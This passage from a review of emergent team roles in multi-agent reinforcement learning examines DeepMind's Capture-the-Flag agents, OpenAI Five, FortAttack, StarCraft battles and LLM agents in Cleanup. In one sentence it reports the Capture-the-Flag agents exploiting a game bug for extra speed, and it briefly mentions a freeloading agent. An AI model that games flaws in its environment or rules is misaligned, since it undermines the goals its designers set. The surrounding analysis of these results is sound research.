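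The four players in each match were always different members of the population, and partners changed from match to match. As in the 2019 football study, this encouraged agents to learn to play with many kinds of teammate and to take whichever job the situation required. If two agents with separate policies had always played together, they could have settled into fixed roles.

The estimates of skill came from Elo ratings, extended to teams by adding the ratings of the members:

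$$\mathbb{P}(\text{blue wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_{\text{blue}} - R_{\text{red}})/400}}$$

R is the sum of the ratings of a team's agents. A single match can't show which of two teammates deserves credit for a win. But because partners keep changing, an agent that regularly helps its teams win ends up with a higher rating than its partners.

### Copying and changing the agents

From time to time, the system compared an agent with another member of the population. It used their ratings to estimate how often a team of two copies of one would beat a team of two copies of the other. If the gap was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, reward table and settings.

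The most plausible reading of the preprint is that an agent copies a rival whose chance of winning is at least 70%. The preprint says that an agent copies when its own estimated chance of winning is "less than 70%", but it also describes this agent as the losing one, which doesn't fit an agent with a 60% chance. Since each team consists of two copies of the same agent, the 70% threshold corresponds to a gap of about 74 Elo points between the individual agents.

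After copying, the system gave each inherited reward or setting a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, so a reward of 1.0 for returning the flag could become 1.2 or 0.8. If the 13 rewards change independently, about half of all copies (0.95^13 ≈ 0.51) inherit all of them unchanged. The agent then played 1,000 matches, or 4.5 million steps, before the system could change its settings again. That was enough for about 1,400 updates of the network, so new rewards had time to affect play.

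Jaderberg and colleagues point out in their original paper on population-based training that the method finds a schedule of settings that changes during training. In Capture the Flag, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag started large and shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture roughly doubled. These changes make sense because a beginner first needs to learn that flags matter, while a better player gains more from stopping the opponents.

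But they don't prove that each change improved the team's results. The system copies the network and the reward table together, so a reward can spread just because it belongs to an agent that is good for other reasons. To test a particular change, researchers would have to train several populations with and without it.

Each agent trained for two billion steps, or about 450,000 matches. Wan (2019) reports the same number of matches for the *Science* version and equates this to roughly four years of play per agent, which is consistent with the 4.3 years that many five-minute matches would last. Since each match trains four agents, the population of 30 must have played about 3.4 million matches.

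### Two speeds and a memory

An agent needs more than a single image to play well. When it sees an empty corridor, it may need to remember whether the corridor leads to its own base or the opponents'. It may also need to stick with a plan, such as carrying a flag home, for many steps. So the FTW agent has two *recurrent networks*, which carry information forward from one step to the next.

The fast network updates at every step, or 15 times per second. The slow network updates once every τ steps, where τ is between about 5 and 20, so it updates between once every third of a second and once every 1.3 seconds. At each update, the slow network predicts what the fast network's internal signal will be over the next τ steps. The fast network produces this signal from the latest images, and the agent's action depends on it. The prediction and the signal are both probability distributions, ℙ and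 ℚ. Leaving out the weights and side tasks, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}}[R_t] - D_{\text{KL}}(\mathbb{Q} \,\|\, \mathbb{P})$$

R_t is the discounted return and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the fast network when it departs from the slow network's prediction.

Suppose A is running towards the opponents' base, and the slow network predicts that it will continue. Reacting to a small change in the image would gain less than the penalty, so A keeps running. If an opponent appears, the possible gain from tagging it can outweigh the penalty, and the fast network can react without waiting for the slow one. The outer loop adjusted both τ and the weight of the penalty.

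The two networks also share an external memory, where the agent can store information and look it up later. The researchers recorded where an agent was when it stored the memories it used most. When it began exploring an unfamiliar indoor maze, the agent mainly recalled its own path. Once it had found the entrances to the two bases, it mostly recalled memories stored there. It learned without instruction to remember the entrances, which are useful landmarks for a player who has to travel between the bases.

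### Which parts of the training mattered?

Jaderberg and colleagues trained simpler versions of the agent, separately for indoor and outdoor maps, to find out what each component contributed. They also tested most versions on "fetch", an indoor task without opponents in which two copies of the same agent collect as many flags as they can.

| Version | Other players in training | Rewards | Recurrent networks | Flags per match in fetch |
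|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, match result only | copies of itself | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | one speed | not reported |
| Self-play with shaping | copies of itself | standard points | one speed | 9 |
| Population with shaping | other agents | standard points | one speed | 14 |
| FTW without two speeds | other agents | evolved | one speed | 23 |
| Full FTW | other agents | evolved | two speeds | 37 |

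The version that learned only from match results stayed near the level of a random player. Adding the standard points allowed agents to learn through self-play, but their rating levelled off below that of strong human players. In the training curves that Jaderberg and colleagues published in 2019, the full FTW agents passed the average human after about 100,000 matches and strong humans after about 180,000. Wan gives the final ratings from the *Science* version as 1600 for the agents, 1300 for strong humans and 1050 for average ones. Because a team's rating is the sum of its players' ratings, a gap of 300 points per player implies that two FTW agents should beat two strong humans about 97% of the time.

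The effect of shaping rewards is clear, because the two self-play versions differ only in their rewards. Moving from self-play to a population raised the fetch score from 9 to 14, but either of two changes could explain the gain. The agents had more varied teammates and opponents, and the system also tuned their settings and replaced weak agents. Testing a population with varied partners, but without tuning or replacing agents, would have helped to separate the two effects.

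Evolved rewards raised the score from 14 to 23, but here too, part of the gain may have come from better starting rewards rather than from evolution. The standard points are zero for seven of the 13 events, including every capture by the opponents, whereas the FTW agents started with a reward or penalty for all 13. Changing a zero by 20% still gives zero, so evolution starting from the standard points could never have added a penalty for conceding a capture. A version that kept its random starting rewards throughout training would show how much evolution added.

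The two-speed design brought the largest gain, from 23 flags to 37. It also raised the score from 30 to 44 when the researchers trained agents on fetch itself. They did not test the external memory on its own in any of the five versions, so its contribution is unclear.

Jaderberg and colleagues treat fetch as a measure of how well agents cooperate while navigating, but two agents that navigate faster will also collect more flags, even if they ignore each other. The game's scripted bots, which know the whole map, collected 14. Comparing a pair's score with a single agent's would help, because if two agents collected more than twice as many flags as one, faster navigation alone couldn't explain the difference.

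### How independent were the agents?

The FTW agents count as independent learners here because each had its own network, and the learning algorithm never used one agent's observations to judge another's actions. In the self-play versions, however, all four players ran the same policy.

The outer loop connected the agents only between matches. It never assigned roles such as defender, but it could strengthen the incentive to defend by raising the penalty for conceding.

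Copying also tends to make agents alike. Just after A copies B, the two have the same network, and they can become different only through later experience and any changes to their settings. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse among the limitations of their method. Another is that the outer loop is "greedy", meaning that it favours agents that are winning now, even if another agent's rewards would lead to better play later.

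The outer loop can favour a specialist while it is rare, but works against it once it becomes common. Suppose a pure defender earns a high rating by winning with attacking partners. Because the rating system adds teammates' ratings together, it predicts that two copies of this defender would make an excellent team, although they would never score. Other agents may then copy the defender. As its copies spread, they meet as teammates more often and win less, which lowers their ratings.

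## What team play did the Capture-the-Flag agents show?

The trained FTW agents guarded their own base and waited in the opponents' base for the next flag. For part of their training, they also followed teammates. A single agent switched between these roles during a match, depending on the situation. It is hard to tell how much teamwork contributed to their wins, because the agents were also quick, accurate and good at navigating.

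### Guarding, camping and following

Jaderberg and colleagues found these behaviours by clustering two-second clips of play. For each version of the agent, they recorded 1,000 matches in which two copies played two scripted bots of medium skill. The bots stayed the same, so changes in the results reflect changes in the agents.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | When it was common |
|---|---|---|
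| Opponent base camping | Waits in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear | Appeared early in training |
| Teammate following | Stays close to a teammate who has the flag | Peaked midway, then mostly disappeared |
| Home base defence | Stays near its own flag | Returned towards the end |

Camping works because a new flag appears in the opponents' base as soon as a player captures the old one. Suppose it takes ten seconds to cross the map and no opponents get in the way. If player A escorts teammate B home and both run back, the team captures a flag every 20 seconds. If A waits in the opponents' base instead, it can pick up the new flag the moment B captures the old one. A then carries it home while B runs back to take A's place, so the team captures a flag every ten seconds. The two players do different jobs at any moment and swap after each capture.

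The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019) reports a disagreement over whether this is teamwork. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, argued that the agents weren't really collaborating, because they only responded to the game and didn't exchange messages. Jaderberg replied that camping is "only possible if it is relying on its teammates". The dispute is partly about definitions, since coordination, as defined earlier, requires only that each player's actions fit what the others are doing, which is possible without messages.

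Jaderberg's argument isn't conclusive, though, because the flag also reappears when an opponent tags the carrier and returns the dropped flag. A camper can therefore benefit when a teammate fails, too. Recording what the teammate was doing each time an agent camped would show how often the two were taking turns. The newspaper also describes agents racing towards the opponents' base when a teammate was about to capture. This is better evidence of coordination, because the right moment to leave depends on the teammate's progress.

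The decline of following fits the same logic. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) say that agents followed teammates less as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. An agent escorting the flag carrier can't also guard the base or wait for the next flag. Another possible explanation is that following a teammate was an easy way to get home through an unfamiliar maze, and agents needed this less once they had learned to remember the entrances to the bases. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether agents still follow teammates on maps where the way home is obvious.

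The agents began defending again as the penalty for conceding a capture grew. The larger penalty may have caused this, since it gives an agent more reason to stay at its home base. But the agents were also facing stronger attackers by then, which makes defence more valuable even if the penalty doesn't change. Training the same agent further with the penalty held at its early value would show whether defence returns anyway.

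The agents' play became less like that of humans later in training. Jaderberg and colleagues compared behavioural fingerprints and found that human play most resembled that of the FTW agent after 200,000 matches, less than halfway through its training. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games*, the agents also discovered and exploited a bug that made a player faster when a teammate shot it in the back.

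### What the agents represented about their teammates

An agent that takes a job because of what its teammate is doing needs information about that teammate. To test whether the agent had this information, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded the activity of its two recurrent networks in 4.5 million game situations. They then trained simple classifiers on weighted sums of this activity to answer 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had seen its teammate recently. They asked each question about five points in time, from the recent past to the near future. The agents' own training did not include answering these questions.

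The classifiers recovered a lot of information. For example, they scored 91% at identifying situations in which both flags were lying away from their bases, compared with 70% for the self-play agent with shaping rewards. This score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would give 50%. Information about the bases and flags appeared first in training, before information about the teammate's situation.

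Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single artificial neurons in the agent's network that tracked one fact about the game. One was active when the agent's teammate held the opponents' flag and inactive otherwise. The network already held this information after about 45,000 matches, but it was spread over many neurons. By about 200,000 matches, a single neuron carried it. The full FTW agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two.

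A neuron counted as selective if it classified more than 97% of 450,000 steps correctly. This threshold may be less demanding than it sounds. If a teammate carries the flag only 10% of the time, a neuron that never responds classifies 90% of steps correctly.

The neuron may also track the flag more than the teammate. The screen shows when someone has taken the opponents' flag, and in a two-player team, if the agent isn't carrying it, its teammate must be. A test of another neuron, which tracked whether an opponent had the agent's flag, suggests that the agents combined several clues. At first this neuron was most sensitive to the part of the image showing the opponent with the flag. Moments later, after the agent's team had recovered the flag, it was most sensitive to the on-screen display.

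The agents' observed races to the opponents' base are the best sign so far that information about a teammate's state affects their behaviour. Even if the neuron recorded that state perfectly, the agent might not act on it. Researchers could test this by switching the neuron on artificially and checking whether the agent heads for the opponents' base.

### Fetching flags without opponents

In the opponent-free "fetch" test described above, scores ranged from 9 flags per match for the self-play agents to 37 for the full FTW agents. Jaderberg and colleagues ran 10,000 of these matches on new indoor maps, and none of the agents had practised fetch.

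Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the full FTW agents learned a way of coordinating in the maze that the simpler versions did not. The scores alone can't establish this, because better navigation would also raise them.

All the published runs used two players. A one-player control would be easy to interpret because there is only one flag to fetch at a time. In the earlier example, with ten seconds between the bases, a lone player captures a flag every 20 seconds. A pair that always runs together does no better, but a pair that takes turns perfectly captures one every ten seconds. If the FTW pair captured nearly twice as many flags as one FTW agent, and the simpler pairs gained much less from a second player, that would be strong evidence that the FTW agents coordinate better.

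Knowing how long a round trip between the bases takes would also help show whether the pair shared the work. Collecting 37 flags in five minutes means one about every eight seconds. If a round trip takes longer than that, no single player could score so often, and the two must have shared the work.

*CooperBench* (2026) tested AI agents that write software and found that agents working together did much worse than one agent given the same total workload. Those agents are very different from the FTW agents, but the result is a reason to compare a team with a single agent rather than assume that a second player helps.

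### Matches with and against people

Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of first-person video games and divided them into five tournaments of eight players. After two practice games against bots, each person played seven games on new indoor maps. Their teammates and opponents were a random mix of other people, full FTW agents and agents without the two-speed design. The players didn't know which were which and couldn't talk to each other.

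A pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of FTW agents. No human pair beat an agent pair in the tournament, and teams of one human and one agent beat agent pairs about 5% of the time. Alphr's *Google DeepMind’s AI is becoming adept at team eSports* gives win probabilities of 74% for the agents, 52% for strong humans and 43% for average humans across matches against mixed opponents. These figures understate the gap between agents and humans because the agents' opponents included other agents.

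The mixed teams of humans and agents matter most for judging teamwork, since the agents had never trained with humans. Lu (2019), in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players*, reports that mixed pairs did better than human pairs and that people preferred agents as teammates. In a survey, participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than the other humans, though they may simply have liked teammates who helped them win.

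Carroll, Shah and colleagues argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that mixed teams of humans and agents may have succeeded because of the agents' individual ability. In a competitive game, an opponent's unexpected mistake helps an agent, but a teammate's can ruin its plan. An agent can therefore beat humans without being good at working with them. In Capture the Flag, a strong agent can also make up for a weak partner by doing most of the work itself.

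Carroll and colleagues tested agents in a version of Overcooked designed to make coordination difficult. In one of its five kitchens, neither cook can serve a soup alone. Agents trained by self-play or in a population did very well with partners like themselves but much worse with a program trained to imitate human players. Agents that had practised with a similar imitation program did better with it. With real people, the pattern was the same but weaker. Training with varied partners therefore doesn't guarantee good teamwork with humans, at least when one skilled player can't do the task alone.

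The Elo ratings above allow a rough check of this argument for Capture the Flag. Based on these ratings, an agent with a strong human should beat two agents about 15% of the time, and an agent with an average human about 4%. Jaderberg and colleagues classed the top fifth of their players as strong, so the expected overall figure is about 6%, close to the 5% they observed. The mixed teams did roughly as well as their members' skill predicts, with no sign that the agents were especially good or seriously bad at working with humans. The check is rough because the ratings may draw on some of the same games and the number of human games was small.

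A stricter test would hold the quality of the other players fixed and change only how familiar they are to the agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes tests of this general kind for a different version of Capture the Flag, putting agents on teams with bots they haven't trained with.

### Two testers look for a weakness

Random pairs of strangers who can't talk are a poor example of human teamwork. In a separate study, Jaderberg and colleagues had two professional games testers team up against a fixed pair of FTW agents. The testers could talk freely and practise for hours.

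They first played on a single complex map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours, they could win consistently, having mapped the agents' preferred routes and worked out how to capture flags while avoiding them. The agents used the same policy in every game, so they couldn't learn from these defeats as a human team might.

The testers then played on maps that changed every game, as in the agents' training. They could no longer rely on known routes and found no strategy that won consistently. Even after 12 hours of practice, they won 25% of the games and drew 6.3%. IEEE Spectrum compares their earlier success to a well-studied set-piece battle, a kind of battle that is rare in real life.

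The testers still did far better than the human pairs in the tournament. Their skill, practice and ability to talk could all have contributed, but the study doesn't show how much each mattered. Their results suggest that the 16-flag gap understates how well a prepared human team can do.

### Were the agents just better at tagging?

A fast and accurate player could win matches without much teamwork by sending opponents back to their base before they get near a flag. Other game-playing systems have drawn similar objections. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveling the Playing Field* that the main criticism of AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, was that it controlled many units at once too efficiently. They argue that no comparison between humans and AI in a game can be completely fair.

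The FTW agents had an advantage at close range. Jaderberg and colleagues measured how long players took to attempt a tag after an opponent first appeared, and what share of attempts succeeded.

| | FTW agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Time to attempt a tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Time to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

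Humans did better at long range, probably because they saw a sharper image and could aim more finely. Reaction speed doesn't seem to explain human skill at this game, since strong and average players had similar response times.

To test how much tagging accuracy mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues made the game ignore some of the agents' tags, without retraining the agents to adapt. Against two medium-skill bots, the agents won almost every game at their normal accuracy of 80% and about 90% of games at 40%. At roughly human accuracy, they still won more often than humans did against the same bots.

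However, the agents' average lead in flags was then about the same as the humans'. Accurate tagging may therefore explain much of the agents' margin of victory, though not all of their wins. The comparison would be more informative with retrained agents and human opponents, because the bots lose too often for their results to show much about the strongest players.

The researchers used the same method to slow down successful tags. The win rate didn't change with delays up to an average of 375 ms, but fell to 85% at 448 ms. Ignoring more tags didn't slow the agents any further, so this test never reached the human average of 627 ms.

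To address reaction time more directly, Jaderberg and colleagues later trained agents that saw everything 267 ms, or four steps, late, and reported the results in the 2019 version of the work. Strong human players won 21% of games against these agents, intermediate players won 12%, and the professional testers won 30%. The delayed agents made about as many tags as humans but picked up, captured and recovered more flags.

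This is good evidence that quick reactions weren't the main reason the agents won. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because two players can make the same number of tags with different numbers of attempts. It also doesn't show that the remaining advantage came from teamwork, since an agent that takes shorter routes will also handle more flags.

Matches with one player on each side could help to separate teamwork from individual skill. The ratings imply that an FTW agent should win about 85% of one-a-side games against a strong human, compared with the 97% given above for pairs. If a pair did clearly better than its members' one-a-side results predict, it would be benefiting from teamwork. Jaderberg and colleagues ran evaluation matches with one to four players per team, but they did so to check whether agents trained in pairs could cope with other team sizes.

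### Situational or fixed roles?

The clearest evidence for situational roles comes from a single match in which Jaderberg and colleagues show one trained agent following its teammate, camping in the opponents' base and defending its own base at different times. The agent switched between these behaviours without a change of policy or partner.

Fixed roles are also an unlikely explanation for the main results, because both teammates in the matches used to record behaviour were copies of one agent. As with the cloned humanoid footballers, neither teammate could have a built-in preference for a job unless the other had it too.

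The published fingerprints don't show how often the two teammates did different jobs at the same moment, because they add up behaviour over time. This could be counted directly from the recorded clips. There is stronger evidence that the agents switched jobs than that teammates consistently chose complementary ones.

There is little sign that the agents had fixed roles. The published comparison covers the FTW agent at different stages of training, two simpler versions of it, and humans. It doesn't compare members of the final population with each other, so it can't rule out that some defended more than others. IEEE Spectrum notes that each agent could specialise a bit because it developed its own policy, but that this was limited because weaker agents copied stronger ones.

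The closest thing to a fixed role appeared in an early experiment, in which the researchers trained agents in permanent pairs. Jaderberg told Lu that one of the two could become a "freeloader" that sat in a corner and did nothing. This was a lasting difference between partners, but not a division of labour, because the idle agent did no useful work. Freeloading could easily arise when an agent gets a reward for its teammate's captures. The researchers responded by pairing agents at random, so that a freeloader could not rely on the same hard-working partner in every match.

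## Do agents divide labour in other games with discrete controls?

Agents have divided labour in several other games, but often because the game gave them different abilities or starting places. The best evidence that similar agents can become lasting specialists comes from a 2026 experiment in which each agent had its own trainable weights. When the same method was used to train a pair of cooks in another game, one cook did most of the work.

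### Five heroes, one network

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, and heroes have different abilities. Computer-controlled soldiers march along three paths, called lanes, that connect the bases. Players earn gold by killing these soldiers and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. Human teams usually direct most of their gold to a few heroes and leave the rest to the others, called supports.

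OpenAI Five, the system described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, controls a team's five heroes with five copies of one network. Teammates share what they can see, so the copies receive almost the same observations and would tend to act alike. Each copy therefore has its own memory and an extra input that identifies its hero. Each copy chooses from thousands of discrete actions about 7.5 times per second.

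These heroes aren't independent learners in the sense used here, because one network learns from the experience of all five. In the final version they also share some information during play, although OpenAI (2018) wrote in a June progress report that they had no explicit communication channel. The five copies of the network pool a quarter of the numbers that summarise the game, and each copy receives the largest value that any of them computed for each number. The copies' inputs differ partly in the hero's previous action, so a copy could pick up traces of what its teammates had just done. OpenAI did not test whether the heroes needed this shared information.

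### Team spirit

OpenAI used a setting called *team spirit*, written τ, to control how far heroes share their rewards. If hero *i* earns an individual reward ρ_i and the average over its team is ρ̄, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

With τ = 0, each hero keeps its own reward. With τ = 1, all five receive the average.

Suppose hero A can either take 100 gold or leave it so that hero B can collect 200. Each unit of gold gives a reward of 0.006, so the team earns 0.6 if A takes the gold and 1.2 if A leaves it. If we ignore all other rewards, A receives the following:

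| Team spirit | A takes 100 gold | A leaves it and B collects 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Leaving the gold doubles the team's income, but A gains from it only if τ is above about 0.83. A low team spirit can therefore discourage a hero from doing a supporting job.

A high team spirit (τ) makes it harder for a beginner to learn what its own actions achieve, because its reward also depends on four teammates. OpenAI therefore raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In short comparison runs, τ = 0 gave the fastest progress at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. OpenAI expected τ = 1 to work best later, but did not test this. A second full training run raised τ only to 0.8, and its players still won more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. Full sharing is not necessary for strong play, although the second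 run also differed in other ways.

These comparisons measured skill, so they don't show whether a higher team spirit led heroes to take more varied jobs. In a small experiment that rewarded only winning and losing, the heroes learned more slowly and played the early game less well, but they still coordinated fights later in the match.

Heroes also need to value distant rewards to make sacrifices for the team. By June 2018, OpenAI had raised the discount factor so that a reward five minutes away counted half as much as an immediate one, whereas in Capture the Flag a reward lost half its weight after 4.6 seconds. A hero could therefore benefit from giving up gold now to help win a fight several minutes later.

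### How much of the division did OpenAI supply?

Some differences came from the choice of heroes before a match began. OpenAI picked heroes at random for training games but used a drafting program for important matches. The program used the network's estimates of its chance of winning with each of about 4.9 million possible pairs of line-ups. In the first game against OG, the reigning world champions, this estimate rose from 53% to 65% after OG's first pick.

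An exhibition match in August 2018 also suggests that the line-up matters. OpenAI (2018) reported that its system won a best-of-three match against strong players but lost the third game, for which the audience had deliberately chosen a difficult set of heroes. A single defeat can't establish that the line-up was the cause, but the result fits the network's estimates.

Another part of the division of labour came from hand-written rules. These determined which items each hero bought and the order in which it improved its abilities. They also determined which heroes bought items for the whole team, such as wards, which reveal parts of the map. This choice was based on the network's prediction of how rich each hero would be at the end of the game compared with its teammates. In human teams, the poorest heroes usually buy these items.

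OpenAI also influenced where the heroes went. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought anyone they met. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold available in the other lanes. OpenAI responded by randomly assigning each hero to one or more lanes in every training game. For each second a hero spent in the wrong lane, it lost 0.15 reward, the same amount it received for gaining 25 gold.

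These assignments made heroes practise apart from each other, but they ended at a random point in each game and changed between games, so they didn't teach any hero to keep one lane permanently. OpenAI later trained a version without the assignments, and it became almost as skilled. The published comparison doesn't report the heroes' positions, so it can't show whether they still crowded into one lane.

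OpenAI Five moved its heroes around the map much more than human teams usually do. OpenAI trained small additional networks to predict whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. In the first game against OG, these networks sometimes predicted that all five heroes were likely to join an attack. At other times, they predicted that one or two heroes would not join, and the replay showed those heroes busy elsewhere.

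The heroes' locations therefore look like situational roles, while their items and abilities create more lasting differences. Those differences belong to the hero rather than to a particular copy of the network, since any copy can control any hero it has trained with. The heroes' abilities and the identity input both break the symmetry between the copies, and their effects are hard to separate because teammates always differ in both.

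### Playing against and beside people

OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professional players at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. After much more training, it beat OG 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of these games, which counted as wins, and OpenAI Five won about 99% of the rest. The 2019 games allowed only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes.

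The commentator Blitz described an earlier version of the system as "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". This expert impression is useful, but some of the system's success may have come from seeing all the available information at once, whereas people have to click and move their view around the map to find it.

OpenAI (2019) found that the system could also play alongside people, although it had trained only with copies of itself. In a show match, both teams included people and bots. Testers said they felt supported, and one player described a bot sacrificing its hero to help.

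The account includes no win rates for comparable mixed and all-human teams. Strong bots may also have made up for their human teammates' mistakes, as Carroll and colleagues suggested for Capture the Flag. A more informative test would measure how well the bots fill the gap when a human changes lanes or stops supporting them.

### Identical agents in FortAttack

Dota 2 heroes have different abilities, but agents with the same abilities can also take different positions. Deka and Sycara (2020), in *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*, studied this in a game called FortAttack, where five attackers try to reach a fort and five guards try to stop them. Every player can fire a laser. The attackers win if one of them reaches the fort, and the guards win if they kill all the attackers or hold out until time runs out.

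The members of each team share one network. Each agent observes the position, direction and speed of every other player. The network weights each opponent and teammate, then outputs a probability for each of a few discrete actions. The two teams train against each other, so when one improves, the other has a reason to change.

The guards first learned to fire continuously in front of the fort. The attackers responded by approaching from several directions until one slipped past at the side. The guards then spread out. Later, most of the attackers advanced on the right while one held back on the left. The guards fired at the larger group, and the attacker on the left entered the fort. The guards eventually learned to cover a wider area.

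Deka and Sycara call the attackers' later strategy deception, but the attackers' rewards suggest a simpler explanation. Only the attacker who enters the fort gets the large reward. The others earn small rewards for moving closer and lose reward when a guard shoots them. They may therefore be trying to enter the fort themselves, while the attacker on the left has learned to wait until the guards are busy.

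This is still a division of labour under the definition used here, because the attackers do different things that together help the team win. But the example doesn't show that the larger group learned to act as a decoy. To test this, you could remove the attacker on the left and see whether the others still advance the same way. If they do, drawing fire probably isn't the reason for their attack.

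Each agent's role depends on its situation. Attackers start at random places near the bottom of the map, so the network they share receives different observations for each one. An agent can start on the left and wait in one match, then charge from the right in the next. If a teammate dies, any survivor can take over its role because they all have the same policy.

Deka and Sycara illustrate the strategies with sample sequences but don't report how often each occurred. Their results are therefore good evidence that identical agents can split up, but weaker evidence that they do so reliably. They also had to balance the game by giving attackers a larger penalty for missed shots. Without it, the attackers always won, and the guards would have had little chance to develop an effective response.

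### Unit types in StarCraft combat

Teammates in StarCraft combat have different abilities, and the games are much shorter than in Dota 2. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained agents that each controlled one unit in small battles. In the scenario called 2s3z, each side has two stalkers, which attack from a distance, and three zealots, which fight at close range.

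The agents learn to reach a goal, reducing the enemy's total health to zero, instead of maximising a detailed reward. If a team reduces enemy health from 500 points to 300, the learning algorithm treats 300 as a goal that the team has reached, so the team can learn even from a battle it loses. It learns which actions tend to lead to different health totals, then chooses those that should lead to zero.

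Each agent acts on its own observations, but all agents share one network. Nimonkar and colleagues call their method independent, although it also uses the team's outcome during learning. In 2s3z, the method's average peak win rate was 95%, while two standard algorithms rewarded only for winning never won a battle.

The agents' behaviour changed before their first victory. They initially fled to the edge of the map, then learned to stand still and shoot approaching enemies. Later, they learned to attack the same target and to retreat between shots. After about eight million steps, stalkers and zealots fought differently, although they ran the same policy.

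Nimonkar and colleagues tested whether the policy used unit types by removing this information from the observations in stages. They ran the test in 2s3z and in two scenarios where the mix of units varied.

| What an agent can observe | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|
| Its own type and its teammates' types | Baseline |
| Its teammates' types only | Small drop |
| No unit types | Much larger drop, to 0% in 2s3z |

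Nimonkar and colleagues conclude that the mix of types on the team matters more to the policy than an agent's own type. This is plausible, but they did not test agents that know only their own type, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing information about teammates from the effect of losing all information about types.

In 2s3z, an agent can also work out its own type from its teammates' types. If it sees one stalker and three zealots, it must be the second stalker. This could explain why hiding its own type has little effect there. In the other two scenarios the mix of units varies, so an agent can't work out its type in the same way, and the results are better evidence that teammates' types matter.

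The drop to 0% is harder to interpret. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that the policy failed partly because it had trained with only one mix of types and then received unfamiliar inputs. Training a new policy without unit types would show whether agents can learn to play without them. Another test would be to label a stalker as a zealot in its input and check whether it moves too close to the enemy.

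Units of different types can behave differently without dividing labour. Even a lone stalker should keep its distance, because it can attack from further away. The evidence for division of labour would be stronger if a stalker changed its behaviour when zealots joined its team, for example by staying behind them. In this experiment, differences in ability break the symmetry between agents. A unit's type gives it a role that lasts the whole battle, but the same policy can play either type.

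### Cleaners and eaters without role labels

Lasting specialists can also develop when agents have the same abilities. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models to play games on a grid. Each model receives a written description of its agent's surroundings and chooses an action, such as cleaning a nearby patch of dirt, from a lettered menu. A separate program then works out the individual moves.

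All agents share one language model, whose weights stay fixed. Each agent also has its own *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that training changes. Each adapter learns only from its own agent's choices, but all agents receive the same team reward. The agents are therefore close to independent learners, although a central program decides which actions each one can choose from.

The learning algorithm compares several matches. If the team earns a total reward R_k in match *k*, the algorithm gives every choice in that match the score

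$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average reward across the matches and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards. Choices with a positive score become more likely. If the team collects 60, 80, 100 and 120 apples in four matches, every choice in the last match gets a score of about 1.34, including the choices of an agent that contributed nothing.

In Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard. Dirt builds up in the river, and apples grow only while the dirt stays below a certain level. Agents earn reward by eating apples but get none directly for cleaning. Under a purely individual reward, each agent would prefer someone else to clean. The shared reward gives agents a reason to clean because they also benefit from the apples that others eat.

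The trained team split into three eaters, three cleaners and one agent that barely moved. The eaters collected about 57 to 60 apples each, while the cleaners collected none. The eaters' combined total is well above the average of 93 apples per match in the main evaluation, so these figures probably come from a different set of matches. Maps of the agents' movements show the eaters mostly in the orchard and the cleaners beside the river.

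When Mao and Perrault gave all seven agents in Cleanup one shared adapter, the team collected only 0.1 apples per match on average. Its score sometimes rose during training but soon fell again. The agents tended to clean together or eat together, leaving the other job undone. OpenAI Five avoided this problem with a shared network and an input that identified each hero. An identity input may not be enough in Cleanup, because agents with one adapter failed to keep different jobs even though an example prompt gives the agent's number.

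Separate adapters weren't enough to divide labour either. In a version where the models wrote out their actions freely instead of choosing from a menu, all seven agents ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed between matches. Mao and Perrault argue that the menu makes it easier for each agent to settle on a distinct set of actions.

The main Cleanup team appears to have fixed roles. Its agents have the same abilities, but random differences in their adapters and early choices can grow during training. For instance, an agent that happens to clean during a successful match becomes more likely to clean again. Its teammates then have more apples, which makes eating more successful for them.

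However, Mao and Perrault checked role assignment in only one training run. They also don't report a test in which agents swap starting positions, which would show whether cleaners always return to the river or take that job partly because of where they start. The number of apples collected varied widely between runs, so it would also be useful to know whether less successful teams formed the same roles.

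Waiting can be a useful job in some games. In Commons Harvest, seven agents share six patches of apples, and a patch dies if they eat its last apple. The trained team usually had about two agents harvesting while the others waited. It kept an average of 2.5 patches alive for the whole match, whereas the untrained models destroyed all six about halfway through. The trained team ate only moderately more apples than the untrained models, so this change was hard to see from reward alone.

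### One recipe, two kitchens

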